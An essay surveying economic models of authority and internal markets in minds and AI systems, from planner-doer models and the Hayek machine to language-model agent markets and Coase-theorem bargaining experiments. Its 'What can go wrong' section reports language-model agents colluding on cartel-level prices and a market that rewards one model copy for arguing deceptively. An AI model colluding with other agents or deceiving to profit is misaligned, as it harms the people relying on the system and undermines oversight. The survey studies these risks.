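For a mind, the main attraction of authority is that it saves repeated negotiation. Suppose two subagents settle each small dispute by deliberating for three minutes. A central authority would take one minute but, because it knows less, would get one decision in ten wrong, and each mistake would be as bad as losing 15 minutes. On average, authority would use the equivalent of 2.5 minutes per dispute, which is better than bargaining. If it got one decision in five wrong, the average would be 4 minutes, and bargaining would be better.

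Williamson's conditions only partly carry over to subagents. Ten years of musical training is a specialised investment, so a subagent that favours music has a lot to lose if the others can reopen the choice of career every year. Frequent conflict is a less clear reason for an authority, because it also makes a lasting contract worth negotiating, as it did for the subagents choosing pizza. Whether an authority or a contract works better probably depends on uncertainty. The subagents can agree once on a rule for a dispute that comes back every evening, but they have to negotiate each new dispute separately, and an authority then saves them more.

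In 1981, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed an early model of authority within a person, based on conflicts between the owners and managers of firms. The model has a planner, who cares about the person's whole life, and a series of doers, each of whom exists for one period and cares only about pleasure in that period. The planner can make temptation less pleasant, for example through guilt, or can limit the doers' options, for example by joining a pension scheme that deducts contributions before the person receives their wages.

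Both methods are forms of control rather than bargaining, as with Ainslie's pigeons, and both have drawbacks. The woman who stays up for late films values tonight's film at 6 and sleep at 5. If her planner makes her feel guilt worth 2, the film's value falls to 4 and she goes to bed. On a night when the film is worth 9, she watches it anyway, and the guilt only makes it less enjoyable. A rule against films on weeknights involves no guilt, but it makes her miss that film too.

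### A planner with limited information

Thaler and Shefrin's planner knows what each doer wants. Brocas and Carrillo (2008) drop this assumption in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*. Their slides for an early version (Brocas and Carrillo 2005) describe a model with two periods. A forward-looking brain system cares about both periods, while an impulsive system cares only about the current one. The forward-looking system can impose any rule, but only the impulsive system knows how much consumption is worth today.

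For example, a planner would like the woman to work three hours every evening, the most she can manage, and to go out afterwards only on special nights. For the impulsive system, going out is worth 6 on a special night and 1.5 on an ordinary one, and each hour of work lowers its payoff by 1. If she has to work three hours either way, the impulsive system gains by treating every night as special. The planner does better by requiring three hours of work if she goes out and one if she stays in. Going out then requires two extra hours of work, which is worthwhile for the impulsive system only on special nights.

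| | Planner knows which nights are special | Planner doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Special night | Works 3 hours, goes out | Works 3 hours, goes out |
| Ordinary night | Works 3 hours, stays in | Works 1 hour, stays in |

The agent therefore loses two hours of work on every ordinary night because of the planner's ignorance. Brocas and Carrillo derive the same kind of link between work and consumption. If the impulsive system also overrates the pleasure it will get, the best rule includes a cap on consumption.

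They also find that a person governed in this way shows decreasing impatience, meaning that a delay matters less to the person the further off it is. Ainslie explains this same pattern with hyperbolic discounting and bargains between successive selves, so observing it doesn't establish whether a person's parts are bargaining or following orders.

A planner can also get information by linking decisions. The planner in Jimenez Gomez's *Evolution of Self Control* (2023) does this to learn about local social norms from a better-informed system. A ration works the same way. If the woman may go out on three nights out of ten, a system that knows which nights are special has a reason to save the ration for them. This works only if that system looks further ahead than tonight, which Brocas and Carrillo's impulsive system does not.

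### Sharing out the brain's capacity

Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2014), in *Resource allocation in the brain*, apply similar reasoning to attention. In their model, a central executive divides limited processing capacity among three systems, each of which cares only about its own task. The executive knows what one system needs, such as the one that controls movement, but not what the other two need.

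If the executive gave more to whichever system reported the greater need, both would exaggerate. A company could discourage this by charging departments for extra resources, but Alonso and colleagues argue from the neuroscience that brain systems have no means of compensating each other. Their solution is to guarantee each of the two systems a minimum and let one exceed its minimum only if the other needs less than its own. Since each system's limit depends only on the other's needs, neither gains anything by exaggerating.

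In one example that fits the model, a person walks down a busy street while listening to a podcast and looking for a shop sign. The executive has 60 units of capacity, and walking could use all of them. Listening and looking each need between 0 and 50 units, with every amount equally likely, and the harm from a shortfall equals the square of its size. The best rule guarantees 10 units each to listening and looking and leaves 40 for walking. Now suppose listening turns out to need only 4 units and looking needs 30.

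| Task | Need | Share if the executive knows the needs | Share if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 60 | 45 | 42 |
| Listening | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Looking | 30 | 15 | 14 |
| Total harm | | 466 | 580 |

Listening needs only 4 of its 10 units, so 4 of the remaining 6 go to looking and 2 to walking. A fully informed executive would give listening nothing, because a shortfall of 4 does little harm, and would spread the shortfalls over all the tasks. With limited information, the person instead performs easy mental tasks perfectly and hard ones badly. Alonso and colleagues prove that no other rule does better on average if each system must be willing to report honestly whatever the others do.

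The brain could follow this rule without elaborate messages. Each system could draw on capacity until it had enough, while the executive decided whether to supply more. This might look as though the systems were taking capacity without any central control, so it would be hard to tell from behaviour that an executive was involved.

Brain imaging gives some support to the idea of an executive. Parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front and side of the brain, become more active when people do two tasks at once than when they do them one after the other. Disrupting part of this region with magnetic pulses made it harder for people to divide their attention. But Alonso and colleagues caution that activity doesn't establish what a region is for, and that some other process could be sharing out the capacity.

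They also cite findings that self-control impairs performance on unrelated mental tasks. That evidence has looked weaker since a 2016 replication in 23 laboratories found almost no effect. Herrmann-Pillath argues more generally, in *From dual systems to dual function* (2019), that theories dividing the mind into two systems fail to meet the standards of causal explanation. Such models may still show what a central authority could achieve, even if no brain region corresponds to the planner.

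Control may also take effort. In a later model, from Brocas and Carrillo's *Value computation and modulation* (2021), one brain system values food by its taste and another can adjust that value with effort. A planner of this kind should leave small temptations unchecked, much as a firm buys services from outside when managing them itself would be too expensive.

### Dividing a budget between two selves

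An authority that knows what its subagents want can govern them without giving detailed orders. In the model by Liu and colleagues, Ego divides a budget between Cold, which takes a broad view, and Hot, which is more drawn to temptation. Ego cares only about a weighted average of their utilities. Each self then spends its share as it likes. Because they share a body, both care about the person's total consumption, regardless of which one bought what.

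In the paper's main example, Cold and Hot both have Cobb-Douglas utility functions, so each prefers to spend a fixed share of the budget on each good. With sole control of a $100 budget, Cold would spend $40 on treats and $60 on ordinary food, while Hot would spend $70 on treats and $30 on ordinary food.

| Cold's budget | Cold buys | Hot buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 food | $70 treats, $10 food | $70 treats, $30 food |
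| $30 | $30 food | $70 treats | $70 treats, $30 food |
| $45 | $45 food | $55 treats | $55 treats, $45 food |
| $60 | $60 food | $40 treats | $40 treats, $60 food |
| $80 | $60 food, $20 treats | $20 treats | $40 treats, $60 food |

If Cold controls $30 or less, the division makes no difference. Cold buys only food, Hot buys that much less food, and the person ends up with Hot's favourite mix. If Cold controls $60 or more, the person ends up with Cold's favourite mix for the same reason. The division matters only between $30 and $60, where each extra dollar for Cold moves a dollar from treats to food.

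In that middle range, neither self can get the mix it wants, and each spends its whole share on one good. When the total is $55 of treats and $45 of food, Cold thinks there are too many treats and buys only food, while Hot thinks there are too few and buys only treats. Each would have bought both goods if it had sole control. Liu and colleagues show that this doesn't depend on the choice of utility functions. If both selves bought some of each good, both would have to be content with the same mix at the same prices, which is impossible if Hot always wants treats more than Cold does.

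Ego always chooses a division in the middle range. When Cold gets $30, the person has Hot's favourite mix, so a small change hardly bothers Hot but clearly benefits Cold. At $60, the roles are reversed. If a unit of treats costs twice as much as a unit of food and Ego weights the selves equally, Ego gives Cold about $46.

Their lopsided spending is not wasteful, because every total between the two favourite mixes is efficient and the selves have no deal left to make. Ego also gets the same mix it would have bought itself. The person therefore acts like a single utility maximiser, although Hot and Cold each keep their own aims.

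Bargaining could lead to the same purchases as Ego's choice. Liu and colleagues show that a suitably defined Nash bargain between Hot and Cold gives them the same utilities as some division of the budget. To tell bargaining from Ego's choice, one would need to see how the person settled on the division, or change what each self could expect without a deal. That change would alter a bargain but need not affect Ego's choice.

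Real shoppers may be less consistent than this Ego. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Laurens Cherchye and others in which people's food purchases became less healthy from January to December. In that study's model, the weights on the healthy and unhealthy selves change over time. If that is right, the central authority doesn't apply one fixed utility function, so its presence doesn't guarantee coherence.

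### When conflict is the best design

All these models start with conflicting parts and describe how an authority should manage them. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, ask why the parts should conflict at all, since internal conflict looks wasteful and evolution might be expected to have removed it. They find mathematically that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible decision-making system can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another, even if the whole system has a single purpose.

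This might happen in a bird with a very small brain. One circuit detects food and pushes the bird towards it, while another detects danger and pushes the bird away. A bird with only one of these circuits would starve or be killed by a cat. A third circuit that weighed food against danger might make better decisions, but it would need energy and space that the bird can't spare. Letting the stronger push win could then be the best available design, even though the two circuits keep working against each other.

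The result shows that conflict can be optimal, but not how often, so conflict alone does not establish failure. The result also fits Coase's reasoning that an authority is worth having only if it does less harm than the disorder it prevents.

### Where to draw the boundaries in an AI system

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) applies Coase's boundary argument to artificial intelligence. Chai proposes an AI system made of modules that compete for computing resources. The parameters inside a module (the numbers the system adjusts as it learns) share an objective and don't compete. Chai argues against making every parameter compete with every other because competition has transaction costs. The system has to register demands, evaluate performance and update allocations, and with enough competitors this would take more computation than the actual work.

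The burden could grow quickly as modules are added, since five modules form 10 possible pairs and fifty form 1,225. But with too few modules, the system learns less about what each use of its resources is worth. Chai therefore places the boundary where coordinating a little more inside a module costs as much as leaving it to competition between modules.

Chai proposes five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, and names them after the five phases of Chinese philosophy (wood, fire, earth, metal and water). The proposal is conceptual. Chai reports no experiment and measures neither of the two costs, so the argument can't establish that five modules are better than four or fifty. To apply Coase's rule, an engineer would have to build versions with different boundaries and compare their performance and computing costs.

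Alonso and colleagues use their model of the brain to derive a more specific rule for where to draw boundaries between systems. An executive that lacks information about what tasks need should assign unimportant mental tasks to a single system and important ones to separate systems. This suggests that the best number of systems depends on the importance of the tasks as well as on communication costs.

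Chai acknowledges that even with good boundaries, the modules might settle into producing bland answers that use few resources and provoke no conflict, and that a human designer still has to decide which modules exist and monitor how they share resources. The designer is therefore an authority too, but one who works outside the machine and sets the rules instead of giving orders.

### How a subagent differs from an employee

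The comparison with firms is weakest on members' freedom to leave. Coase stressed that firms arise voluntarily and noted that a contract with no limits on the employer's power would be voluntary slavery, which the law would not enforce. Since workers can quit, an employer has to offer them at least as much as they could get elsewhere. A firm's survival is therefore some evidence that its members benefit from it.

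A subagent can't leave the agent it belongs to. Brocas and Carrillo state in their slides that the model has no individual rationality constraint, meaning a requirement that each party do at least as well as it would by staying out. The planner can therefore impose a rule that leaves the impulsive system worse off than it would be with no planner, so orderly behaviour isn't evidence that the subagents would have agreed to the rule.

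The planner can't stop dealing with a subagent either. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who saw the boss mainly as a monitor of joint work, argued that an employer's real power is the power to stop dealing with a worker, but nobody can dismiss a craving for cigarettes. Coase's employer can also go back to the market when managing a task becomes too expensive. A planner can do so only if someone outside the person sells self-control, as clinics and makers of alarm clocks do.

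Assets are a less clear case. The owner of a machine has bargaining power because they can refuse to let others use it. No subagent has legal title to anything, but some have a kind of possession. A craving can occupy a person's attention, and the need for sleep will eventually take over the body whatever the planner wants. Hot's share of the budget is weaker than property, because Ego can reduce it next time.

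Subagents have no courts, and in this respect they resemble the divisions of a firm more than its employees. An employee can sue an employer, but Williamson observed that courts generally refuse to hear disputes between two divisions of the same company, so head office has the last word. A subagent can ask for resources, exaggerate its needs or work badly, but it can't appeal to anyone above the authority that governs it.

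A designer can give a machine's parts some protections that a mind's parts lack. Chai suggests, for example, guaranteeing each module at least 5% of total resources. If the central controller couldn't override this minimum, each module would have a secure entitlement, which is one requirement for bargaining.

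## The view that internal markets can coordinate a mind or machine

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have proposed systems whose parts buy resources, or control over the next action, from each other. In such a system, a module with a guaranteed share of the machine's resources can sell that share. An internal market gives subagents a currency, which the parts of a human mind seem to lack. It may also coordinate them without a central part that knows what all the others need.

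### Rules that pay the rules before them

The computer scientist John Holland built programs out of many simple rules, each of which acts when some condition holds. It is hard to tell which rules deserve credit when such a program succeeds. For example, a robot might open a door and then plug itself into a charger on the other side. Only plugging in earns a reward, but opening the door made it possible.

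Holland's solution, published in 1985, was the bucket brigade. As Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, rules bid for the right to act, and each winner pays its bid to the winner of the previous step.

Suppose each rule bids a tenth of its wealth, both rules start with 100, and charging earns a reward of 20. On the first run, the plug rule pays the door rule 10 and earns 20, so its wealth rises to 110. On the second run, it pays the door rule 11. After many runs, both rules have about 200 and bid about 20, so the door rule earns as much as the plug rule, even though no part of the program traces the reward back to the door.

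In Holland's systems, several rules could be active at once, and they usually shared any reward. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that a rule could profit just by being active at the right moment. If three useful rules share a reward of 90, each gets 30. If a useless fourth rule is also active, each of the four gets 22.50. Systems of this type rarely formed stable chains of more than a few rules.

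### Programs that pay rent

In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed a way to share a computer's resources among programs that different people have written for different purposes. They called it agoric computing, after the Greek agora, or marketplace.

Many operating systems gave each running process an equal turn on the processor. If two programs run one process each, each program gets half of the time. But if one of them starts two more processes, it gets three quarters. This rule ignores which work is more urgent and favours programs that start more processes.

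In an agoric system, processor time and memory have owners, who charge for their use. Each program passes its costs on to whichever program or person it serves, and may add a fee. If one person owns the whole machine, the money circulates inside it, but the prices still help programs decide how to use resources. Suppose a program can store a result for 5 cents an hour or recompute it for 1 cent per request. At eight requests an hour, it should store the result. If demand for memory pushes the rent up to 10 cents, it should delete the result and recompute it when needed. The program can make this decision itself, without a central scheduler tracking how often people ask for the result.

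Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, designed initial rules for markets that allocate a computer's processor time and memory. Programs bid for processor time at auction, and a bid can rise automatically until it succeeds. Programs also pay retainers to keep other programs in memory. A program that receives no payments can't pay its rent and loses its place in memory.

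Miller and Drexler thought markets among programs had an advantage over human markets because a computer can prevent one program from taking another's memory, whereas a law can only punish theft. This could remove much of the enforcement cost that makes a person's internal bargains fragile.

They also applied Coase's explanation of firms to programs, which they thought would form "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". In very small programs, keeping accounts uses more resources than it saves. Somewhat larger ones should keep accounts but not negotiate, and only large ones should do both.

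The paper was a proposal, and its evidence came mostly from human markets. It also cited simulations by Spencer Star, in which simple programs traded about as efficiently as people do in laboratory auctions. Miller and Drexler thought nobody had built a full agoric system because most software was still small enough for a few programmers to plan.

### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum used secure ownership to solve Holland's problem of credit. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) introduced the Hayek machine. It is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people use knowledge no central planner could collect. In the version Baum and Durdanovic tested, the agents are small computer programs, and each round has four steps.

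1. Each agent simulates its action and estimates how much the resulting situation would be worth. It bids that amount, or all its wealth if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction and takes control of the world.
3. It carries out its action and collects any reward.
4. It sells control in the next auction and keeps the price.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 100 for delivering a parcel from a locked storeroom, and three agents act in turn.

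| Agent's action | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocks the storeroom | 60 | 75 from the next agent | 15 |
| Fetches the parcel | 75 | 90 from the next agent | 15 |
| Delivers the parcel | 90 | 100 as a reward | 10 |

The first agent has no previous owner to pay, so its payment of 60 leaves the market, and the three agents together make a profit of 40. A rival that also fetches parcels could bid 80 and still make a profit of 10. The agent that unlocks the storeroom would then receive 80 instead of 75. Competition over later steps therefore raises the income from earlier ones.

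Agents that get rich create mutated copies of themselves, give them starting capital and take a share of their profits. All agents pay a small tax on the computing they use. The system removes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

### Why money and property matter

In Coase's examples, the plant can harm the farmer because each owns only part of what the waste affects. In the Hayek machine, one agent owns the whole world at a time, so any damage it does lowers the price at which it can sell. An agent that smashes the parcel might win control by bidding 91, but other agents won't pay much for a robot with a broken parcel, so it loses most of its bid and soon goes bankrupt.

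This works only if the system conserves money, meaning sellers receive exactly what buyers pay. If sellers received 5 more than buyers paid, two agents could sell control back and forth forever, making 5 on each sale, and never deliver the parcel. Baum and Durdanovic saw this failure several times, sometimes because of bugs in their code. Whenever agents could create money, they did so and stopped cooperating on the task. When money leaked out too fast, the economy collapsed into more or less random agents.

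Property has to be secure too. An owner in the Hayek machine can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because the owner pays its bid to itself. Some of Holland's successors chose winners at random, with chances proportional to their bids. Under that rule, an owner that bids 90 against another agent's 10 loses control one time in ten. A task that needs the higher bidder to win ten such auctions in a row succeeds only about 35% of the time.

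If money is conserved, property is secure, and agents make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing what the whole system earns from the world. The first agents are random code and make many bad trades, so the system relies on bankruptcy to remove them.

### Stacking blocks

Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on a puzzle called Blocks World, which has four stacks of coloured blocks. The first stack is a pattern, and the other three contain the same colours in random order. The program can move the top block from one of these three stacks to another. It has a limited number of moves to copy the pattern on to one particular stack and then declare that it has finished. It gets a reward only for a complete copy.

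In some runs, the agents had a built-in function that counted how many blocks at the bottom of the copy were correct. With this hint, the machine solved almost all problems with 100-block patterns. In the best run, which used three colours, it solved almost 90% of the 200-block problems. Training took about a week on a desktop computer of the time.

The agents divided the work among themselves. A few removed wrong blocks from the copy, about a thousand tried different ways of adding correct ones, and others declared the problem finished. Hundreds of agents might act in turn before a reward arrived.

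Without the hint, the machine learned an approximate version of the counting function and solved patterns of about 50 blocks. In other runs, the researchers added an instruction that chose at random between two pieces of code. This helped the machine discover the exact function, but the runs were about a hundred times slower, and after a week the machine could reliably solve patterns of only 20 blocks. An earlier version, which Baum (1999) describes in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, could solve patterns of any size, but only with simple hints and rewards for partial progress.

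A neural network trained on an easier version of the puzzle managed four blocks without the hint and eight with it. That comparison favors the market, because the network saw only the top five blocks of each stack, while the Hayek machine's agents could inspect whole stacks. A better comparison is with Hayek machine runs that differed only in choosing auction winners at random, with probability proportional to their bids. Those runs never got past six blocks, even with the hint, so the market's rules clearly affected performance.

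The machine did less well on other puzzles. It learned to solve about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube and then stopped improving, because each further step needed a longer piece of code than chance was likely to produce. In Rush Hour, a game about freeing a car from a traffic jam, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles across several runs, but no more than nine in any single run.

Baum and Durdanovic also let agents earn money by designing other agents. This worked 30% to 50% better than replacing their designs with mutated ones, but it took so much computing that the system did no better overall than the simpler version.

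### Auctions that make honesty pay

In the Hayek machine, the winner pays its own bid, so agents have a reason to bid less than control is worth to them. Suppose control is worth 10 to an agent and its best rival bids 7. The agent would do best to bid just over 7, but it has to guess the rival's bid. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the agent can bid 10 and pay only 7. A lower bid would not reduce the price and might lose the auction. A higher bid would change the result only if it beat a rival's bid of more than 10, and then the agent would pay more than control is worth to it.

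Chang and colleagues used Vickrey auctions to prove that self-interested bidding can lead to the best behaviour for the whole system. They say nobody had shown this for the earlier designs. In their framework, each agent has one fixed action and learns only how much to bid. The right bid is the total reward the system can expect if that agent acts now and the best agent acts at every later step. If all agents bid this amount, the highest bidder is always the best one to act.

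Suppose each agent's payoff from winning is this expected reward minus the price. Honest bidding is then best whatever the others do. But a real agent doesn't know the expected reward. Chang and colleagues therefore give the winner

payoff = reward + γ × (highest bid in the next auction) − (second-highest bid in this auction),

where γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later income. Because the next bid depends on other agents, the guarantee is weaker. Honest bidding is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each agent does best to bid honestly if all the others do.

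The formula also creates money, because the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest. An agent could raise its bid without paying more, which would inflate the income of whoever acted before it. To prevent this, Chang and colleagues include at least two agents with the same action. These clones value control equally, so in the honest equilibrium the two highest bids are equal and the system conserves money.

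The theorem does not guarantee that agents will learn to bid honestly. Suppose control is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to beat it, so neither has a reason to change its bid. Clones add competition, but a single clone that bid 100 could still deter all the others. If the task has a fixed end, repeatedly eliminating bids that are never better than another bid and sometimes worse leaves honest bidding as the only equilibrium.

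In the simplest experiment, four actions gave rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Agents with clones learned to bid closest to these values, and their system made the best choices. In another, the system had to move along a row of six positions to earn a reward at the far end. Systems without clones failed to learn the best route. The system that learned most efficiently used clones and paid sellers only the second-highest bid. When sellers received the highest bid instead, the agent that moved backwards outbid the one that moved forwards, even with clones.

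A market also learned to choose among ready-made skills for getting through two rooms to a coloured goal. When the researchers moved the reward to a different goal, the market adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills. In a third task, a market learned to rotate and shift images of handwritten digits until a classifier could recognize them, with an average score of 0.933 out of 1. These are small problems, and the researchers supplied the agents' actions, so the agents had to learn only when to act.

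### Markets in goods and markets of language models

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, note that in all these systems, agents trade the whole world at once. They call this a deep market and propose wide markets, in which agents trade separate goods. In a wide market, an agent has to value only the goods it uses, and many agents can work at the same time.

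Suppose an agent in an internal market turns flour into bread. If an extra kilo of flour makes 1.5 loaves and each loaf sells for $2, the kilo is worth $3 to that agent. If another agent can produce 4 extra kilos of flour with a bag of fertiliser, the bag is worth $12. Multiplying these rates backwards along the chain gives each price. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, uses the same arithmetic to work out how much each of a network's internal numbers contributed to its error.

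Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that one can describe an ordinary layered network as a deep market in which each layer is an agent. The network and the market compute the same outputs, but the market learns by redistributing wealth instead of by backpropagation. The paper reports no experiments. It also assumes a procedure that finds prices at which every good has a buyer, although computing such prices is often intractable.

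In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Hayek machine from language models. All the agents in a market use the same model, but each has its own instructions about when to bid and what to do. Most can do only part of the job, such as planning or using one search tool. Agents pay rent, go bankrupt if they lose too much, and produce mutated copies if they succeed. The researchers compared the markets with systems that had access to everything the task required.

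| Task | Market | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, best run | 57.0% | 51.9% |
| Mathematics, average run | 43.9% | 51.9% |
| Financial research, average run | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| Chip design, energy × time (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 |
| Moving data between clouds, average cost (lower is better) | 673 | 930 |

The markets improved with training, starting from 15.9% accuracy in mathematics. But only the best run beat a single unrestricted agent, and the average run did worse.

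Trading may not account for most of the improvement. On a test of only 20 financial research questions, removing the auctions lowered the average score from 52.5% to 48%, a difference of about one correct answer. The score fell to 33.5% when successful agents could no longer leave copies, and to 26% when the system stopped replacing failed agents with corrected versions.

After training, Qi and colleagues freeze the bids and stop all payments. The highest bidder still acts, but the bids now work as a fixed order of priority. The team has also tested only small markets so far, with 10 to 17 agents, according to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*.

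### What can go wrong

Auctions take computing time. In Blocks World, a thousand or more agents might simulate their actions before one of them acted. If 17 language-model agents each have to read the situation before each of 20 steps, the system makes 340 readings to choose 20 actions. Miller and Drexler proposed grouping small programs into larger units that trade less often. They also reported Terry Stanley's suggestion that a system could work by day without keeping accounts, then replay the day's work at night with full accounts to find better choices. Qi and colleagues do something similar when they stop payments after training. Running without accounts saves work only if the lessons from earlier accounts stay useful for a while.

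A market with few bidders gives poor prices. If only one agent can fetch the parcel, it can bid 1 and keep almost everything the next agent pays, which leaves little for the agent that unlocked the storeroom. Chang and colleagues saw this in their row of six positions. Without clones to compete with each agent, bids in the systems that conserved money fell almost to zero, so hardly any of the final reward reached the earlier steps. Clones are a practical remedy for a machine because software is easy to copy, but it is harder to see what would compete with a person's need for sleep.

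Clones help only if they compete. If two clones agreed to bid 1 for control worth 10, they would keep 9 at the expense of whoever acted before them. Qi and colleagues show that bankruptcy is sure to remove a cartel only if every group of members that might survive loses money in its dealings with outsiders. A cartel that pays outsiders 20 and earns 25 can last indefinitely, whatever its members pay each other.

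Language models may be prone to collusion. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) reviews experiments in which GPT-4 agents ran competing firms. Their prices drifted above the competitive level even when they couldn't communicate, and nearly reached cartel levels when they could. A newcomer that outbids a cartel would break it up, but one running on the same model might join it instead.

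Qi and colleagues also tested whether one capable agent would take over a market of specialists. They added an agent that could use all four financial research tools. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single copy while some specialists kept spreading. This is some evidence against monopoly, but it comes from one task and doesn't rule out a cartel of specialists.

Agents may also profit by misleading each other. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes a market in which one copy of a language model estimates the probability that a claim is true, and another earns more the further its arguments move that estimate, so it has a reason to argue deceptively. The first copy can examine earlier arguments, which offers some protection, but the experiments assumed that both copies acted in good faith.

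Speculative bubbles are another risk, because an agent may pay too much for control if it expects the next agent to pay even more. Baum found that bids that adjust over time can inflate in this way. Qi and colleagues tried letting language models choose their own bids, but got better results by giving each new agent a fixed bid slightly above its rivals'. Prices then change only when agents enter the market or go bankrupt, but each agent bids the same amount whether a problem is easy or hard.

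Designers also have to set the market's rules, including the auction, the rent, the number of clones and the reward. Baum and Durdanovic found that moderate changes in taxes and profit shares made little difference, but breaking the rules on money or property was ruinous. In the mathematics task, Qi and colleagues found that raising the rent tenfold, or making the reward much larger or smaller, lowered the average score by 2 to 5 points. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) argues that designers should make a market's rules explicit and analyse them before studying how AI agents behave in it. For example, a market that handles orders strictly one after another favours the fastest agent.

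The choice of reward matters most to whether subagents will act as one. An agent in the Hayek machine survives by making money, and new money comes only from the designer's chosen task, so the agents have no lasting disagreement about goals. A subagent that cares about sleep and one that cares about work do disagree this way, and they would trade for a currency only if each could use it to get what it wanted. These experiments show that a market can coordinate parts that serve one goal, which is easier than reconciling parts with different goals.

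### Why gradient-trained networks overtook markets

Neural networks became the standard approach to AI, while market-based systems remained rare. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give two practical reasons. A market has to store many more agents than it uses at once, and it finds new ones by trying candidates blindly. Backpropagation guides the search much better, because one backward pass through a network with a million adjustable numbers computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each number would affect the error. The Hayek machine has to create an agent, wait for it to win an auction and then check whether it makes money.

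Baum and Durdanovic's failures fit this explanation. Their agents could coordinate hundreds of steps, but the system stalled when it needed a long new piece of code. The stall came from how the system produced new agents, so it isn't evidence against trading itself. Markets can also be combined with gradient training. Chang and colleagues' agents bid against each other in auctions, and each agent used a neural network trained with gradients to decide how much to bid.

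Backpropagation weakens the case for internal markets in another way. If one designer controls every part of a system and can calculate how each part affects the result, the designer can work out the equivalent of prices directly, so the parts don't need property, money or auctions. A market is more useful when nobody can make that calculation, for example when the parts are separate programs that search company filings or run tests on code. Qi and colleagues' markets work in this setting, although their agents got most of their skills from the gradient training of the underlying language model. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest a hybrid that normally learns by backpropagation and turns to a market only when it expects a change in the network's structure to be worthwhile.

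## Whether people and AI agents reach efficient deals

The views that rely on bargaining all assume that parties make the deals available to them when transaction costs are low. Economists have tested this assumption on people since the early 1980s, and computer scientists have recently begun testing it on AI agents that negotiate contracts with each other.

### A chart and a coin toss

The best-known experiments are by the economist Elizabeth Hoffman and the legal scholar Matthew Spitzer. The first, reported in *The Coase Theorem: Some Experimental Tests* (1982), put two students in a room with a chart of options. One version looked like this.

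| Option | Pays A | Pays B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $12 | $12 |
| 1 | $4 | $10 | $14 |
| 2 | $6 | $6 | $12 |
| 3 | $8 | $4 | $12 |
| 4 | $9 | $2 | $11 |
| 5 | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| 6 | $11 | $0 | $11 |

A coin toss made one student the controller, who could pick any option without the other's consent. The other student could try to persuade the controller and offer some of their own earnings. The experimenters carried out any payment the two wrote into an agreement form.

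If the efficiency claim is right, the students should choose option 1, which has the highest total. If A is the controller, A can get $11 from option 6 without a deal. Option 1 pays A only $4, so B has to offer A more than $7 of the $10 that option 1 pays B. If B is the controller, B can get $12 from option 0, so A has to offer B more than $2 of the $4 that option 1 pays A.

Nearly all pairs of students found the efficient deal in experiments surveyed by McAdams (1998). When the students could see each other's payoffs, 23 of 24 pairs chose the option with the highest total payoff. When each student saw only their own payoffs but could talk about them, 19 of 20 pairs did. Among groups of three with full information, 27 of 29 did. Groups of three did worst when they had limited information and two controllers, and the lower of the two numbers the controllers picked determined everyone's payoff.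 Only 9 of these 15 groups reached the highest total.

How the students divided the money is harder to explain. If A is the controller and the two split $14 equally, A gets $7, $4 less than A could get by ignoring B. Yet Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues (2023) report in *Behind the Screens* that a third of the pairs that bargained once split the money equally, as did 90% of those that bargained twice.

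Equal splits are consistent with the Coase theorem, which doesn't predict how the parties will divide the payoff. They are evidence, though, against models in which each side's terms depend on what it could get without a deal. In Henkel's model, for example, a self that would do well in a fight gets better terms, but many controllers didn't use their advantage.

### Earning the right to decide

Hoffman and Spitzer suspected that winning a coin toss didn't make people feel entitled to the larger share. In their next study, *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness* (1985), they chose some controllers by a coin toss and others by a game. They also told some controllers that they had earned the role.

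| How the controller got the role | Decisions | Highest total | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 22 | 20 | 10 |
| Coin toss, "earned" | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Game | 22 | 18 | 9 |
| Game, "earned" | 22 | 21 | 4 |

The changes made little difference to efficiency. Across all four conditions, the pairs reached the highest total in 78 of 86 decisions, or 91%. But controllers who had won the game and been told they had earned the role got an average of $4.52 more than half the money, compared with $1.00 more for controllers who had only won a coin toss. With $14 to divide, $4.52 more than half would be $11.52, about what a self-interested A would accept.

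Neither study included pairs that couldn't make side payments, so it was unclear whether the deals caused the efficient choices. Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee added this comparison in a very similar 1985 experiment, which McAdams describes. Without side payments, none of 12 decisions reached the highest total, compared with 15 of 17 when side payments were allowed.

Harrison and McKee also tried a rule under which the two students shared control and risked a poor outcome if they failed to agree. Under that rule, 33 of 34 decisions reached the highest total. An equal split is less puzzling under shared control, because neither student has a better fallback. Some of Hoffman and Spitzer's students may have treated the coin toss as a formality and bargained as though they shared control.

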